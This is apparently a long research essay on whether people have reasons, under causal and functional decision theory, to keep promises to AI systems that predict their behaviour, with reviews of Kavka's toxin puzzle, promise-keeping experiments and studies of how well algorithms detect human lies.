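If the driver recognises one kind of person better than the other, the disposition to pay does better when she rescues payers more than V/(V − c) times as often as non-payers. With a rescue worth V = $1,500 and a payment of c = $1,000, she must rescue payers more than three times as often. A suspicious driver who rescues 30 percent of payers and 5 percent of non-payers therefore gives people a reason to be payers, even though she misjudges most payers.

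### The same promise made to an AI

Suppose a researcher wants access to a hospital's records, which an AI system manages. She promises to delete her copy when her study ends, but nobody can check whether she does. Access is worth $1,500 to her if she keeps the copy and $500 if she deletes it. The AI grants access only to people it expects to delete their copies. This is the hitchhiker's problem with V = $1,500 and c = $1,000, so she does better on average by being someone who would delete the copy if the AI's accuracy is above 75 percent. An AI might also grant a loan to someone who promises to repay it, or help with a dangerous experiment if the person running it promises to follow the safety rules.

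People make similar predictions about each other. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* quotes the science educator Nicky Case on a child who will let a parent into her room only if she predicts that the parent won't read her diary, even though she would never find out if the parent did. The post's author doubts that people predict each other well enough for this to be the best example, and finds AI more compelling.

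The argument for deleting the copy has three premises:

- The AI's forecast depends on how the researcher decides, and not just on her profession or on what other researchers have done.
- The AI rewards honesty, so it grants access if it expects her to keep her promise and refuses if it doesn't.
- Access is worth enough more than honesty costs her, given the AI's accuracy.

Current systems might not satisfy any of these. Peng and colleagues tested digital twins whose correlation with people's answers would correspond to about 60 percent accuracy on an evenly split choice. At that accuracy, access would have to be worth more than three times what she would lose by deleting the copy. Even then, the first premise could fail.

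### When honesty pays under every theory

Many reasons to be honest with an AI have nothing to do with Newcomb's problem. For example, the AI may detect a lie as the person tells it. Suppose the researcher doesn't have ethics approval for her study. If she admits this, she gets limited access worth $500. If she claims to have approval, she gets full access worth $1,500, unless the AI detects the lie and refuses her any access. Honesty has the higher expected value if the AI detects more than two thirds of such lies. This is also true under CDT, because the lie would cause the refusal.

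The AI may also find out later that she broke a promise, and stop dealing with her. If each future request would be worth $500 to her, losing three of them would cost her more than the $1,000 she would gain by keeping the copy. A borrower who will need another loan has the same kind of causal reason to repay.

As in the case of the man who pads his hours while working from home, FDT gives a person a separate reason to keep a promise only when the AI forecasts whether she will keep it and breaking it would have no later consequences for her. Topper calls this an "instantaneous reputational cost". In classical game theory, what someone does in this round can affect only her future reputation. But if others can partly see how she makes decisions, what she plans to do in this round can affect how they treat her now.

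CDT gives her a reason to promise sincerely, since an insincere promise is a lie that the AI could detect. But she can promise sincerely only if she expects to delete the copy, and a follower of CDT who knows herself well expects not to delete it. She doesn't face this problem when she says whether she has ethics approval, because that is already settled and she can tell the truth about it whatever she does later.

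Promises of this kind are probably rare. If an AI keeps records for years or shares them with other systems, few dealings with it lack later consequences. And if nobody ever finds out who kept their copies, the AI can't learn from its mistakes. It would have to learn from promises that somebody could check, and people may behave differently when nobody can. The AI's accuracy is therefore hardest to establish in the cases where FDT's extra reason matters.

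### Does this justify being honest about everything?

Suppose the researcher deletes her copy because the AI rewards people who would. She might still tell it that she enjoyed its summary of her paper when she didn't. If the AI foresees this lie but doesn't penalise it, the argument gives her no reason to tell the truth. FDT selects the best response to each situation, so it can recommend both keeping the promise and telling the lie.

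The philosopher David Gauthier had earlier proposed a theory with a similar limit, called constrained maximization. As Darwall (2022) describes it, people should keep mutually beneficial agreements in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma and otherwise do what is best for themselves. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, says Gauthier recommends a disposition to behave morally toward others who share that disposition. A person who followed this theory would owe nothing to an AI that wouldn't keep its word, but whether an AI would keep its word is a separate question.

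A better predictor may even weaken the case for general honesty. A driver who reads faces might get only a rough impression of how trustworthy someone is, and so could refuse a ride to a person who habitually tells small lies. A superhuman AI might recognise that the researcher would delete the records even though she flatters people. She would then have a stronger reason to keep the promises it rewards, and less reason to be honest about anything else. If she can't be trusted to judge which lies are safe, a simple rule of never lying might still be wise, though people may not be able to keep to such a rule.

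Developers who want AI systems to trust them have proposed limited honesty too. For instance, Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* would have a company mark the statements an AI can rely on, but let the company test the AI in made-up situations.

The second premise also fails if the AI uses truthful answers against the person. Suppose an insurer's AI asks a customer whether she has had chest pains, and a truthful yes would raise her premium by $2,000. The AI is rewarding good health rather than honesty. She may still have a causal reason to tell the truth, because the insurer might refuse to pay her claims if it found out she had lied. Without such a penalty, the argument from prediction gives her no reason to admit to the chest pains.

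She could also refuse to answer, since a person can be reliably honest without answering every question. But people without chest pains are usually happy to say so, so the AI may infer from her silence that she has them. If it can already predict her answer from her other records, neither silence nor a lie would hide much. Silence protects her best from an AI that predicts poorly and doesn't treat a refusal as a bad sign. It doesn't help the researcher, who has to make a promise to get access.

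### Threats against people who keep their word

Being known to keep promises can also make someone a target. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish people's private messages unless they promise to pay him $1,000 next week, and he has no hold over them once they promise. He gains nothing by threatening people who would break the promise, so he uses an AI to find people who would keep it. An honest person can protect herself without becoming a liar by predictably refusing to make such promises.

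FDT supports this kind of refusal. In a case Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program herself. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay, so they are worth blackmailing. A follower of FDT refuses even after the program has started, and so is rarely blackmailed.

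Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is extremely accurate, though. Suppose she always blackmails people who would pay, and mistakenly blackmails a small share of those who wouldn't. At an error rate of 0.09 percent, refusing costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. Above 0.1 percent, FDT recommends paying. The driver had to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, because the hitchhiker risks $1,000 for a chance at $1,000,000, while someone who refuses to pay the blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000. So an AI with mediocre accuracy could give people good reason to keep a promise but no reason to defy a threat.

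### Can a good disposition require an irrational act?

Even if the researcher is better off being someone who would delete her copy, deleting it might still be irrational. But Gauthier argued, as MacIntosh explains, that if it is rational to acquire a moral disposition for its benefits, it is also rational to act on it.

Parfit disagreed. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, summarises Parfit's view of the theory that each person should do what is best for herself. People are often worse off if they are disposed never to deny themselves anything, so the theory can imply that they should acquire a different disposition. But Parfit didn't think this made the theory fail on its own terms. On his view, it can be rational for the hitchhiker to become someone who pays, even though paying is irrational.

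In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One tries to make the other his slave by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The other might be better off if he were disposed to ignore threats, because threatening him would then be pointless. But suppose he is threatened anyway, and can save both their lives by handing over a coconut. Parfit denies that the usefulness of the disposition makes it rational to ignore the threat.

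In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, makes a similar objection to FDT. He imagines a woman with a secret that would ruin her if it came out. A blackmailer will keep it for a single payment of $1. He is very good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and she is certain that nothing like this will happen again. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, she should refuse because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed, but Schwarz objects that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Similarly, the researcher already has the records, so deleting her copy can't affect whether the AI grants her access, and it costs her $1,000.

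Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for keeping the promise in cases like this. First, even a follower of CDT would bind herself to keep it before the forecast if she could. They think that if it is rational to bind herself, it is also rational to act as if she had, without the trouble and expense of doing so. Second, they argue that in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold, because seeing a full box would lead her to take both boxes. It seems strange that following a theory of rational choice would lead people to pay to avoid information. Their third and main argument is that people who follow FDT end up better off. They ask how another theory could be correct if we would want a beloved daughter to follow FDT.

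Schwarz replies that it depends on how we measure success. If we compare two researchers who both have access, the one who keeps her copy is $1,000 better off. If we compare researchers before the AI decides whether to grant access, we also have to count how often each kind gets it. The formula V/(2V − c) assumes the second comparison, so we can't use it to decide which comparison is right. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime by following FDT. But he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of decisions, however those decisions came about. He admits that he can't prove this, and that neither side can prove its verdict on the $1 blackmail from neutral premises.

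Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem at hand. Schwarz thinks this begs the question, because a defender of CDT can say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the box. He also describes a case where FDT seems to make people worse off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably never have been born. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children, even though he exists whatever he chooses.

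A commenter on Schwarz's post quotes another reader's reply to him, that a person who seems to be facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of herself. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real. Neal's argument about simulations challenges that confidence only if the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them in detail.

Gauthier later adopted a more restrictive view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). According to MacIntosh (2022), he held that it is never rational to act on an intention when you expect doing so to make your life worse than if you had never had it. Under this rule, the hitchhiker can rationally pay, because getting home $1,000 poorer is better than being left in the desert. But the victim of the $1 blackmail shouldn't refuse to pay, because being ruined is worse than having been someone who pays $1. The rule therefore gives the same answer as FDT about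 the hitchhiker and the same answer as Schwarz about the blackmail.

This makes promises less reliable when things go badly. Suppose someone borrows money for a business, intending to repay it, and the business fails. Gauthier's rule forbids her to repay if doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never intended to repay and so never got the loan. A lender that could predict this would know that it couldn't rely on her in the cases that matter most to it.

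Schwarz suggests that people could instead get the benefits of being predictable by changing what they care about. A proud person might rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer, in which case CDT would tell her to refuse. If the researcher would give up more than $1,000 to avoid feeling bad about breaking her word, CDT tells her to delete the copy. Even a follower of CDT therefore has a reason to want a strong conscience before an accurate AI makes its forecast. With such a conscience, she could keep her promise without acting irrationally under any of the three theories.

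### Prudence and moral duty

These arguments are about whether honesty benefits the honest person, not whether she has a moral duty to be honest. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may confuse the two. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but would take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, although the two problems have the same structure. One possible reason is that a hitchhiker who didn't pay would be betraying someone who saved her life.

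The researcher's duty to delete the records may be mainly to the patients, who have an interest in their privacy however well the AI predicts her. If the AI's accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, she would lose her prudential reason to be someone who deletes them, but the patients' interest would not change. If a criminal's AI offered her a large reward for promising to help sell the records, she might have a prudential reason to be someone who keeps that promise, but she would have no moral duty to keep it.

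She could also owe honesty to the AI itself, but only if its interests matter morally. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* makes a similar distinction about what developers should tell AI systems. Its main reason for honesty is that people and AIs could then make deals that benefit both. A separate reason is that deceiving an AI might wrong it.

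## Can people keep to a policy that a better predictor would reward?

The researcher who wants the hospital's records may be convinced that she would do better as someone who deletes her copy, but believing this doesn't make her that kind of person. Once the AI has granted access, deleting the copy costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. When she makes the promise, she can foresee that she will notice this at the end of her study.

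A lie detector would pass her if she sincerely intended to delete the copy, but a predictor forecasts what she will do months later. People sincerely make New Year's resolutions that their friends expect them to break. If the AI can predict her behavior better than she can, it may refuse her access even though she believes her own promise.

### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Sometimes people seem unable even to form the sincere intention. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will check her intention. If she passes, she will have the money by ten the next morning, and she can keep it whether or not she drinks.

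She would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She knows this tonight, so she expects not to drink it. If she plans to form the intention and drop it after midnight, she doesn't intend to drink the toxin. The contract also forbids workarounds such as hiring a hypnotist or signing away her savings if she fails to drink. As midnight approaches, she keeps telling herself that she will drink it.

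Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like. A million dollars wouldn't get someone to believe that Paris is in Spain, because belief depends on evidence. Intention depends in a similar way on reasons for acting, and she has a million reasons to intend to drink the toxin but none to drink it. Philosophers still disagree about exactly which constraints on intention the puzzle reveals, as Rudy-Hiller (2019) explains in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*

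Someone less clear-headed might find it easier to intend to drink the toxin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) suggests that many people would fear a jinx if they took the money and then didn't drink. Because of that fear, they could expect to drink the toxin, and so could intend to. But nobody can choose to adopt a superstition just because it would be profitable.

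Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces the perfect scanner with a fallible lie detector. Let M be the prize, T what the person would pay to avoid the illness, and r the probability that the detector is right, whether she lies or tells the truth. Wapner assumes that anyone who intends to drink the toxin will do so. Intending to drink is then worth rM − T on average. Falsely claiming to intend it is worth (1 − r)M, so the real intention is worth more when

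r > 1/2 + T/(2M).

This is the threshold for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, with the illness in place of the small prize. If avoiding the illness is worth $100,000 to her, the detector needs to be right just over 55 percent of the time. Wapner still considers the model a failure, because following it requires an intention that a rational person can't form. He knew of no experiment testing whether people can form it.

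The scanner in Kavka's toxin puzzle reads what a person intends at midnight rather than predicting what she will do, so the best outcome for her is to sincerely intend to drink the toxin and then change her mind for a reason she didn't foresee. *Examining boxing and toxin* (Goldstein 2003) describes a player of Newcomb's game who is tormented by a similar wish. She wants to have the temperament of a one-boxer and then, when she chooses, to undergo an unplanned change and take both boxes. This could work against a machine that reads intentions, but a good enough predictor would foresee the change.

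### Can it be rational to follow through?

Gauthier thinks it is rational to drink the toxin. He begins with two farmers who would both do better if they harvested together. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the other's a week later. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he would lose nothing by taking his neighbour's help and not returning it. The neighbour knows this and won't help him without a sincere assurance that he will return the help.

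The first farmer could give a sincere assurance and later break it. But he can't choose to do both, because someone who plans to break an assurance isn't giving it sincerely. The best course of action he can choose as a whole is to give the assurance and honour it, so Gauthier concludes that honouring it is rational. Gauthier judges a way of deliberating by all its effects on how a person's life goes, including the opportunities it opens up, and a farmer whose deliberation leads him to honour his assurances gets help with his harvest.

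Gauthier replies that people who think it mad to drink the toxin would accept a much worse way of getting the money. They would spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning, if that would convince the billionaire. Simply deciding to drink it is better, since it avoids the night on the couch. Edward McClennen reaches the same conclusion with his theory of resolute choice, on which a person who did well to adopt a plan can have reason to carry it out even if she now prefers not to.

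If the researcher accepts this argument, she can promise sincerely to delete her copy. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find the conclusion about the toxin completely counterintuitive. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the objection that strong resolution leaves too little room for the person's agency when she acts, as if she were a machine locked into the plan. She may also find Gauthier convincing while she wants the records and much less convincing once she has them, so the AI would have to predict which argument she will believe at the end of the study.

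Michael Bratman defends a more modest view. Planning would be useless if we reopened every decision whenever our preferences shifted, so there is some rational pressure to stick to a plan. He adds a "no-regret" condition, which a plan meets if the person would be glad at the end that she had kept to it and would regret having given it up. A plan to save for retirement can meet this condition. The saver may want to spend this month's contribution on a small luxury, but if she does this every month, she will be sorry when she retires.

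The toxin case doesn't meet the condition. Someone who pours the toxin away will have little to regret, because drinking it would have made them ill that evening and brought no further benefit. The researcher won't regret keeping her copy either, unless she feels guilty about it. Bratman's account works for the saver because her reward is still to come when she is tempted, whereas the AI rewards the researcher before she has to do anything.

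Hinchman (2017) asks why a person who has to act should defer to their earlier self, who formed the intention. He answers that people understand their commitments as a kind of story, and can expect to be "swept along" by it when the time comes. This seems true of many people who train for a marathon, but it is less clear that it would be true of anyone who had committed to deleting a file.

### Resolutions and habits

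Richard Holton focuses more on how people resist temptation than on the toxin puzzle. He thinks temptation often changes a person's judgment. The researcher may start to think that her promise only covered the original study, or that the patients wouldn't mind. As Liberman (2016) explains in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Holton takes a resolution to be a pair of intentions. In her case, one is to delete the copy, and the other is not to let later inclinations change that decision.

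Liberman objects that temptation can undermine the intention about the intention just as easily. If the researcher can persuade herself that keeping the copy is harmless, she can also persuade herself that reconsidering is harmless. Liberman proposes replacing the extra intention with a desire. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) argues that this fails too, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so salient that any further reasons for holding out won't be enough.

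A habit may work better because the person doesn't have to persuade herself to follow it each time. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasises that people often stick to an intention without considering whether to rethink it. A researcher who has closed twenty projects by deleting the data may do it again without asking what she gains. Wapner gives the example of a golfer's follow-through, which happens after the ball has left the club and so can't affect it. But a golfer who knew she couldn't follow through couldn't make the right swing.

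A habit also gives an AI better evidence, since records of those twenty projects are a better basis for prediction than a resolution made the night before. But if nobody can check deletions, the records may show only that she reported deleting the data. She is also more likely to stop and think when she has more to gain from breaking the habit. Someone who deletes worthless files without thinking might hesitate over one worth $1,000.

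### Guilt and anger as commitments

In *Passions within Reason*, the economist Robert Frank (1988) argues that emotions can solve this kind of problem. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody would find out. Someone who gets furious when cheated may retaliate even when retaliating does her great harm, which makes her a bad target. These emotions don't benefit people at the moment they act, but can benefit them beforehand if others can recognise the emotions.

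Frank thinks people can recognise honest people, though imperfectly, because the signs are hard to fake. For instance, grief and fear move certain facial muscles that most people can't move at will. Nobody would deal with cheats if the signs were perfectly reliable, and honest people would have no advantage if the signs were worthless. Frank expects a mixture of honest people and cheats, since people will check each other less when cheats are rare, which helps the remaining cheats.

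In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) tested whether strangers can predict each other's choices. Students talked in groups of three for half an hour. Each student then played a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices. Of 161 predictions of cooperation, 130 were right, and of 37 predictions of defection, 21 were right. So players expected cooperation from 89 percent of those who cooperated and from 60 percent of those who defected.

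This is like the hitchhiker's problem, where being disposed to keep a promise benefits you if it raises your chance of rescue enough. If the AI read people as well as these students did, and granted access to everyone it expected to be honest, honest people would get access about 1.5 times as often as dishonest ones. Being honest would then benefit people if keeping the promise took away less than about a third of the value of access. Deleting the copy takes away two thirds of that value for the researcher, so she would have no selfish reason to be honest with an AI that read people no better than this.

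A machine could do better than the students, depending on how its developers train it. If they train it on what people later did, it may find signs of guilt that no human observer would notice. If they train it on human judgments of who seems sincere, it will learn to recognise people who seem sincere, including good liars. Typed messages don't show facial expressions, and anyone can type that she would feel awful about breaking her word. People could also practise on a copy of the machine until they found a manner that it rated as sincere.

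### Promises that cost nothing to break

Experiments suggest that many people keep promises even when there is no penalty for breaking them. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had pairs of students play a game for money. Player A could end the game, in which case each got $5. If A continued, player B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A a five-in-six chance of $12. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or the roll had failed.

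Of the 45 Bs who couldn't send A a message, 44 percent chose to roll, compared with 67 percent of the 42 who could write to A first. The messages weren't binding, but As trusted them to some extent, and the share of As who continued rose from 56 to 74 percent. A third of the Bs who could send a message still chose the $14, so an AI that believed every message would make a lot of mistakes.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result by guilt. A promise leads A to expect more, and B doesn't want to let A down. Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) tested this against the simpler idea that people dislike breaking their word. Participants exchanged messages in pairs, and then about half of the deciders got a new partner. These deciders could see what someone else had promised the new partner, who didn't know about the switch. The new partner therefore expected just as much, but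 because of someone else's promise.

Among people who still had the partner they had made a promise to, 73 percent chose to roll, compared with 54 percent of those whose new partner had received a promise from someone else. This suggests that people care whether the promise was their own. *Promises and Expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2017) later found that expectations matter too, when the person deciding is the one who made the promise.

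The difference could matter for promises to an AI. If people keep their word only to avoid disappointing someone, they might feel free to break a promise to a system they think can't be disappointed, but if they dislike breaking their word as such, they might keep a promise to any recipient. None of these experiments used an AI as the recipient, and rolling the die cost B only $4, whereas the researcher would have to give up $1,000.

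A dislike of breaking one's word fits Schwarz's suggestion that people can become predictable by changing what they care about. Nozick described a similar idea, "symbolic utility", which the Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses. The researcher might see keeping this copy as a symbol of a life of breaking promises, and care about that even though one copy makes little difference. If she does care, a good predictor will take that into account.

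### Belief in a watchful god

No one has yet lived with an AI that could reliably predict their choices, but many people believe that a god knows everything they do and think. In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016) studied 591 people in eight communities, from Fiji to Siberia. Each participant had 30 coins and two cups, which belonged to different people. Before placing each coin, the participant silently picked a cup and rolled a die, which determined whether the coin was supposed to go into that cup or the other one. Nobody else could know which cup the participant had picked, so cheating was undetectable on any single coin.

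Honest players would put about 15 coins in each cup on average. Many favoured themselves or their own community over distant strangers of the same religion, but those who described their god as more knowing and more punishing tended to give the strangers more. Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern with 2,228 people in 15 societies. These are correlations, and people who already care about fairness may be more inclined to believe in a god who enforces it.

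Experiments that remind people of God avoid this problem, but their results conflict. In *God Is Watching You*, Shariff and Norenzayan (2007) gave people $10 to share with a stranger. In their first study, which had only 50 participants, people who first unscrambled sentences containing religious words gave $4.22 on average, compared with $1.84 for people who had no such task. Gomes and McCullough (2015) repeated the experiment with about 650 people and found no such effect.

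*Is the call to prayer a call to cooperate?* (Duhaime, 2015) reports a field experiment in which 69 Muslim shopkeepers in Marrakech chose how to divide money between themselves and a charity. Nearly all chose the most generous option when they could hear the call to prayer, compared with about 60 percent at other times. The study is small, but it suggests that belief alone may not be enough to keep people to a policy, since the shopkeepers presumably believed in God all day but were more generous when reminded of him.

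These beliefs also differ from Newcomb's problem because a god who sees a theft and punishes it later gives the thief an ordinary causal reason not to steal, as a camera would. A god who has already rewarded people for what he knew they would do would be a closer parallel, but these studies didn't ask about that kind of god. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people behave when they think something is watching them than of how they would respond to a prediction of what they will do.

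### Penalties and locked doors

Kavka bans outside incentives because they would make the puzzle too easy. In real life people often use them, and some pay for them. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account that they would forfeit if they failed a urine test for nicotine six months later. Only 11 percent of those offered the account signed up, but smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't. If the offer helped only those who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points.

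The difference was still present in a surprise test at twelve months. By then no money was at stake, so the penalty may have helped some smokers form a new habit. But few people want such contracts. In a trial of stop-smoking programmes, Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) found that 90 percent of people accepted one that offered rewards, while 14 percent accepted one that also required them to risk $150 of their own.

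The researcher could leave a deposit with the hospital, which she would forfeit if she was found to have kept her copy. This works only if somebody could find the copy. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the deposit must be more than $10,000 to outweigh the $1,000 she would gain by keeping it. The hospital could instead let her analyse the records only on its own computers, so that she never has a copy to delete. Like Odysseus tied to the mast, she would then have no choice to make, so the forecast would be easy.

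### What changes the forecast

A good predictor should respond to anything that will still affect the researcher when her study ends. A conscience strong enough to outweigh $1,000 will still affect her then, and so will a settled habit or a penalty she can't escape. A resolution might, if her resolutions tend to last. Saying "I promise", or feeling sincere while she says it, changes the forecast only to the extent that people who do so are more likely to delete their copies. Practised remorse may fool a weak predictor without making her more likely to delete the copy.

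She also has to change before the AI makes its forecast, and in a way that it can detect. The hospital's AI can verify a deposit in seconds, but it may need years of evidence to distinguish someone who has really reformed from someone who is pretending. A person who used to break her promises could therefore become reliable and still be refused access. A penalty may be her only quick way to get the records, even if she no longer needs one to keep her word.

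## Do machines detect lies, and do people lie less because of it?

The hospital's AI may need years of records to learn whether the researcher keeps her promises. If the AI could tell that she was lying when she promised to delete her copy, it could refuse her immediately. She would then have a reason not to lie under any of the three decision theories.

### How well machines detect lies

Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, asked people to each write one true and one false statement about their plans for the next weekend. Writers could earn £2 if a later reader believed the false one. The researchers used 1,536 statements by 768 people to train and test a classifier based on BERT, an open language model from Google. It classified 66.9 percent of the statements correctly. People who read statements without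 its help were right 46.5 percent of the time, not significantly different from guessing.

The classifier recognised 80.8 percent of the lies but only 52.9 percent of the true statements. Suppose the hospital's AI judged promises this well, and that everyone who promised sincerely kept her word. It would grant access to 52.9 percent of sincere researchers and 19.2 percent of insincere ones, a ratio of about 2.75. With the sums in the earlier example, the ratio has to be above three for honesty to be the better choice, so this classifier would fall just short. It would deter a researcher from falsely claiming ethics approval, since that required catching only two thirds of lies, but it would also turn away 47 percent of the people who truthfully said they had approval.

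Other detectors do about as well. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4 percent when half the statements are lies. After adjustment for other differences between studies, large language models did slightly worse than much older statistical methods, while smaller models like BERT did a few points better. The average may be too high, because only about a quarter of the models in the wider review were tested on a dataset other than the one they had learned from, and accuracy on such data was about five points lower. Few studies used statements that the researchers could fully verify.

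Psychologists who score statements by hand also reach about 70 percent. Loconte and colleagues think researchers won't do better without changing their methods, for instance by collecting lies they can verify. It may also be that people's words don't contain enough information to separate lies from truths, in which case a more intelligent reader wouldn't do much better. But an AI could use other evidence. If the hospital keeps a list of approved studies, its AI can look the researcher up instead of judging how she sounds. It can't look up what she will do when her study ends, however.

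A general-purpose chat model can be much worse at detecting lies than a trained classifier. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports twelve studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that is now several generations old. The model did best on statements about friends, where it was right 57.7 percent of the time and tended to believe people. In interrogations about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of people to be lying. Human judges are right more than 70 percent of the time on some interviews, but the model's accuracy on those fell to 15.9 percent when the share of liars was realistic.

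*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies, the model correctly identified 85.8 percent of lies and 19.5 percent of truths. Calling 83 percent of people liars at random would have worked almost as well. These results may reveal little about the AI systems of late 2026. The language models that Loconte and colleagues give as examples, such as GPT-4.5, are also well behind current ones, and how well the newest systems detect human lies is still unknown.

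### Forecasting who will keep a promise

The British game show *Golden Balls* is closer to the hospital's problem because its contestants say what they will do and may then do otherwise. Two contestants talk briefly, and then each secretly chooses to split or steal a prize that averages over £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Nearly all contestants say they will split, but 46 percent steal.

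Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, trained an algorithm on the contestants' facial expressions, voices and words, including whether they made an explicit promise. The algorithm's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.71, meaning it had a 71% chance of rating a randomly chosen stealer as more likely to steal than a randomly chosen splitter. People who watched the same conversations scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

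Comparing two people is easier than judging one person alone. If the scores of stealers and splitters follow bell curves of equal width, the algorithm's AUC of 0.71 corresponds to an accuracy of about 65 percent, and people's AUC of 0.54 to about 53 percent. So the algorithm predicts strangers' choices much better than people do, but it is still below the 75 percent accuracy that would give the researcher a selfish reason to keep her promise.

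### When most people are telling the truth

Experiments often use equal numbers of lies and truths, but in many real settings most people are honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, and a detector is right 67 percent of the time on both lies and truths. It flags 67 of the lies and 297 of the 900 true statements, so only 67 of the 364 flagged statements, or about 18 percent, are lies.

If b is the share of statements that are lies and r is the detector's accuracy, the share of accusations that are correct is

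br/(br + (1 − b)(1 − r)).

If one statement in ten is a lie, only 24 percent of a detector's accusations are correct at 74.4 percent accuracy, the average in the meta-analysis. For half of its accusations to be correct, the detector needs 90 percent accuracy. If only one statement in a hundred is a lie, it needs 99 percent.

Of the 636 statements the detector lets through, 33 are lies, so it still cuts the share of lies from 10 percent to about 5. But a hospital that used it this way would turn away a third of its honest applicants. These mistakes also weaken the incentive to be honest, because someone who promises sincerely may still not get access.

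### What people do with a lie detector

A detector's effect on liars also depends on whether people act on its results. In the second part of the weekend-plans study, 2,040 judges each read one statement and decided whether to accuse its author of lying. They knew half the statements were lies. A correct decision earned them 50p, and an accusation put the author's £2 bonus at risk. Without the detector, judges accused only 19 percent of authors.

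Some judges could buy the detector's prediction for 5p, and 31 percent of them did. When the detector predicted a lie, 85 percent of these buyers made an accusation, compared with 40 percent of judges who were shown the prediction without asking for it. In another group, von Schenk and colleagues let judges request the prediction but then withheld it. Those who had requested it did not accuse significantly more often than the rest, so buyers weren't simply keener to accuse people.

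The table shows how often authors faced an accusation. The figures follow from the accusation rates and accuracies that von Schenk and colleagues report.

| Who decided | Lies that led to an accusation | True statements that led to an accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with no detector | 15.7% | 22.7% |
| Judges who could buy the prediction | 32.5% | 31.0% |
| Judges who all saw the prediction | 36.9% | 23.9% |
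| The detector alone | 80.8% | 47.1% |

When judges could buy the prediction, they accused both liars and honest authors more often. Honest authors were almost as likely to be accused as liars, so the detector gave authors hardly any reason to tell the truth. When all the judges saw the prediction, lying raised an author's risk of being accused by 13 percentage points, an average loss of 26p from a £2 bonus. Each group judged only 255 true and 255 false statements, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

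People also overrule detectors that are better than they are. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements with verdicts from a made-up AI, which was right either 54 or 89 percent of the time. Participants rated each statement on a 100-point scale from lie to truth. When the AI's verdict was "lie", their ratings were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end than the AI's, and this gap was larger when the AI was more confident. When its verdict was "truth", their ratings were on average 5 points closer to the deceptive end. With the 89 percent accurate AI, participants' final judgments had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone.

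Part of the effect of confidence may be arithmetic. Someone who ignores the AI and always answers near the middle of the scale will be further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. The difference between accusations and other verdicts is more informative, and it fits the common finding that people tend to assume others are honest. That assumption was a mistake in the experiment, where half the statements were lies, but it would be more sensible in ordinary life. If one statement in ten is a lie, an accusation from a detector with 89 percent accuracy is wrong slightly more often than it is right.

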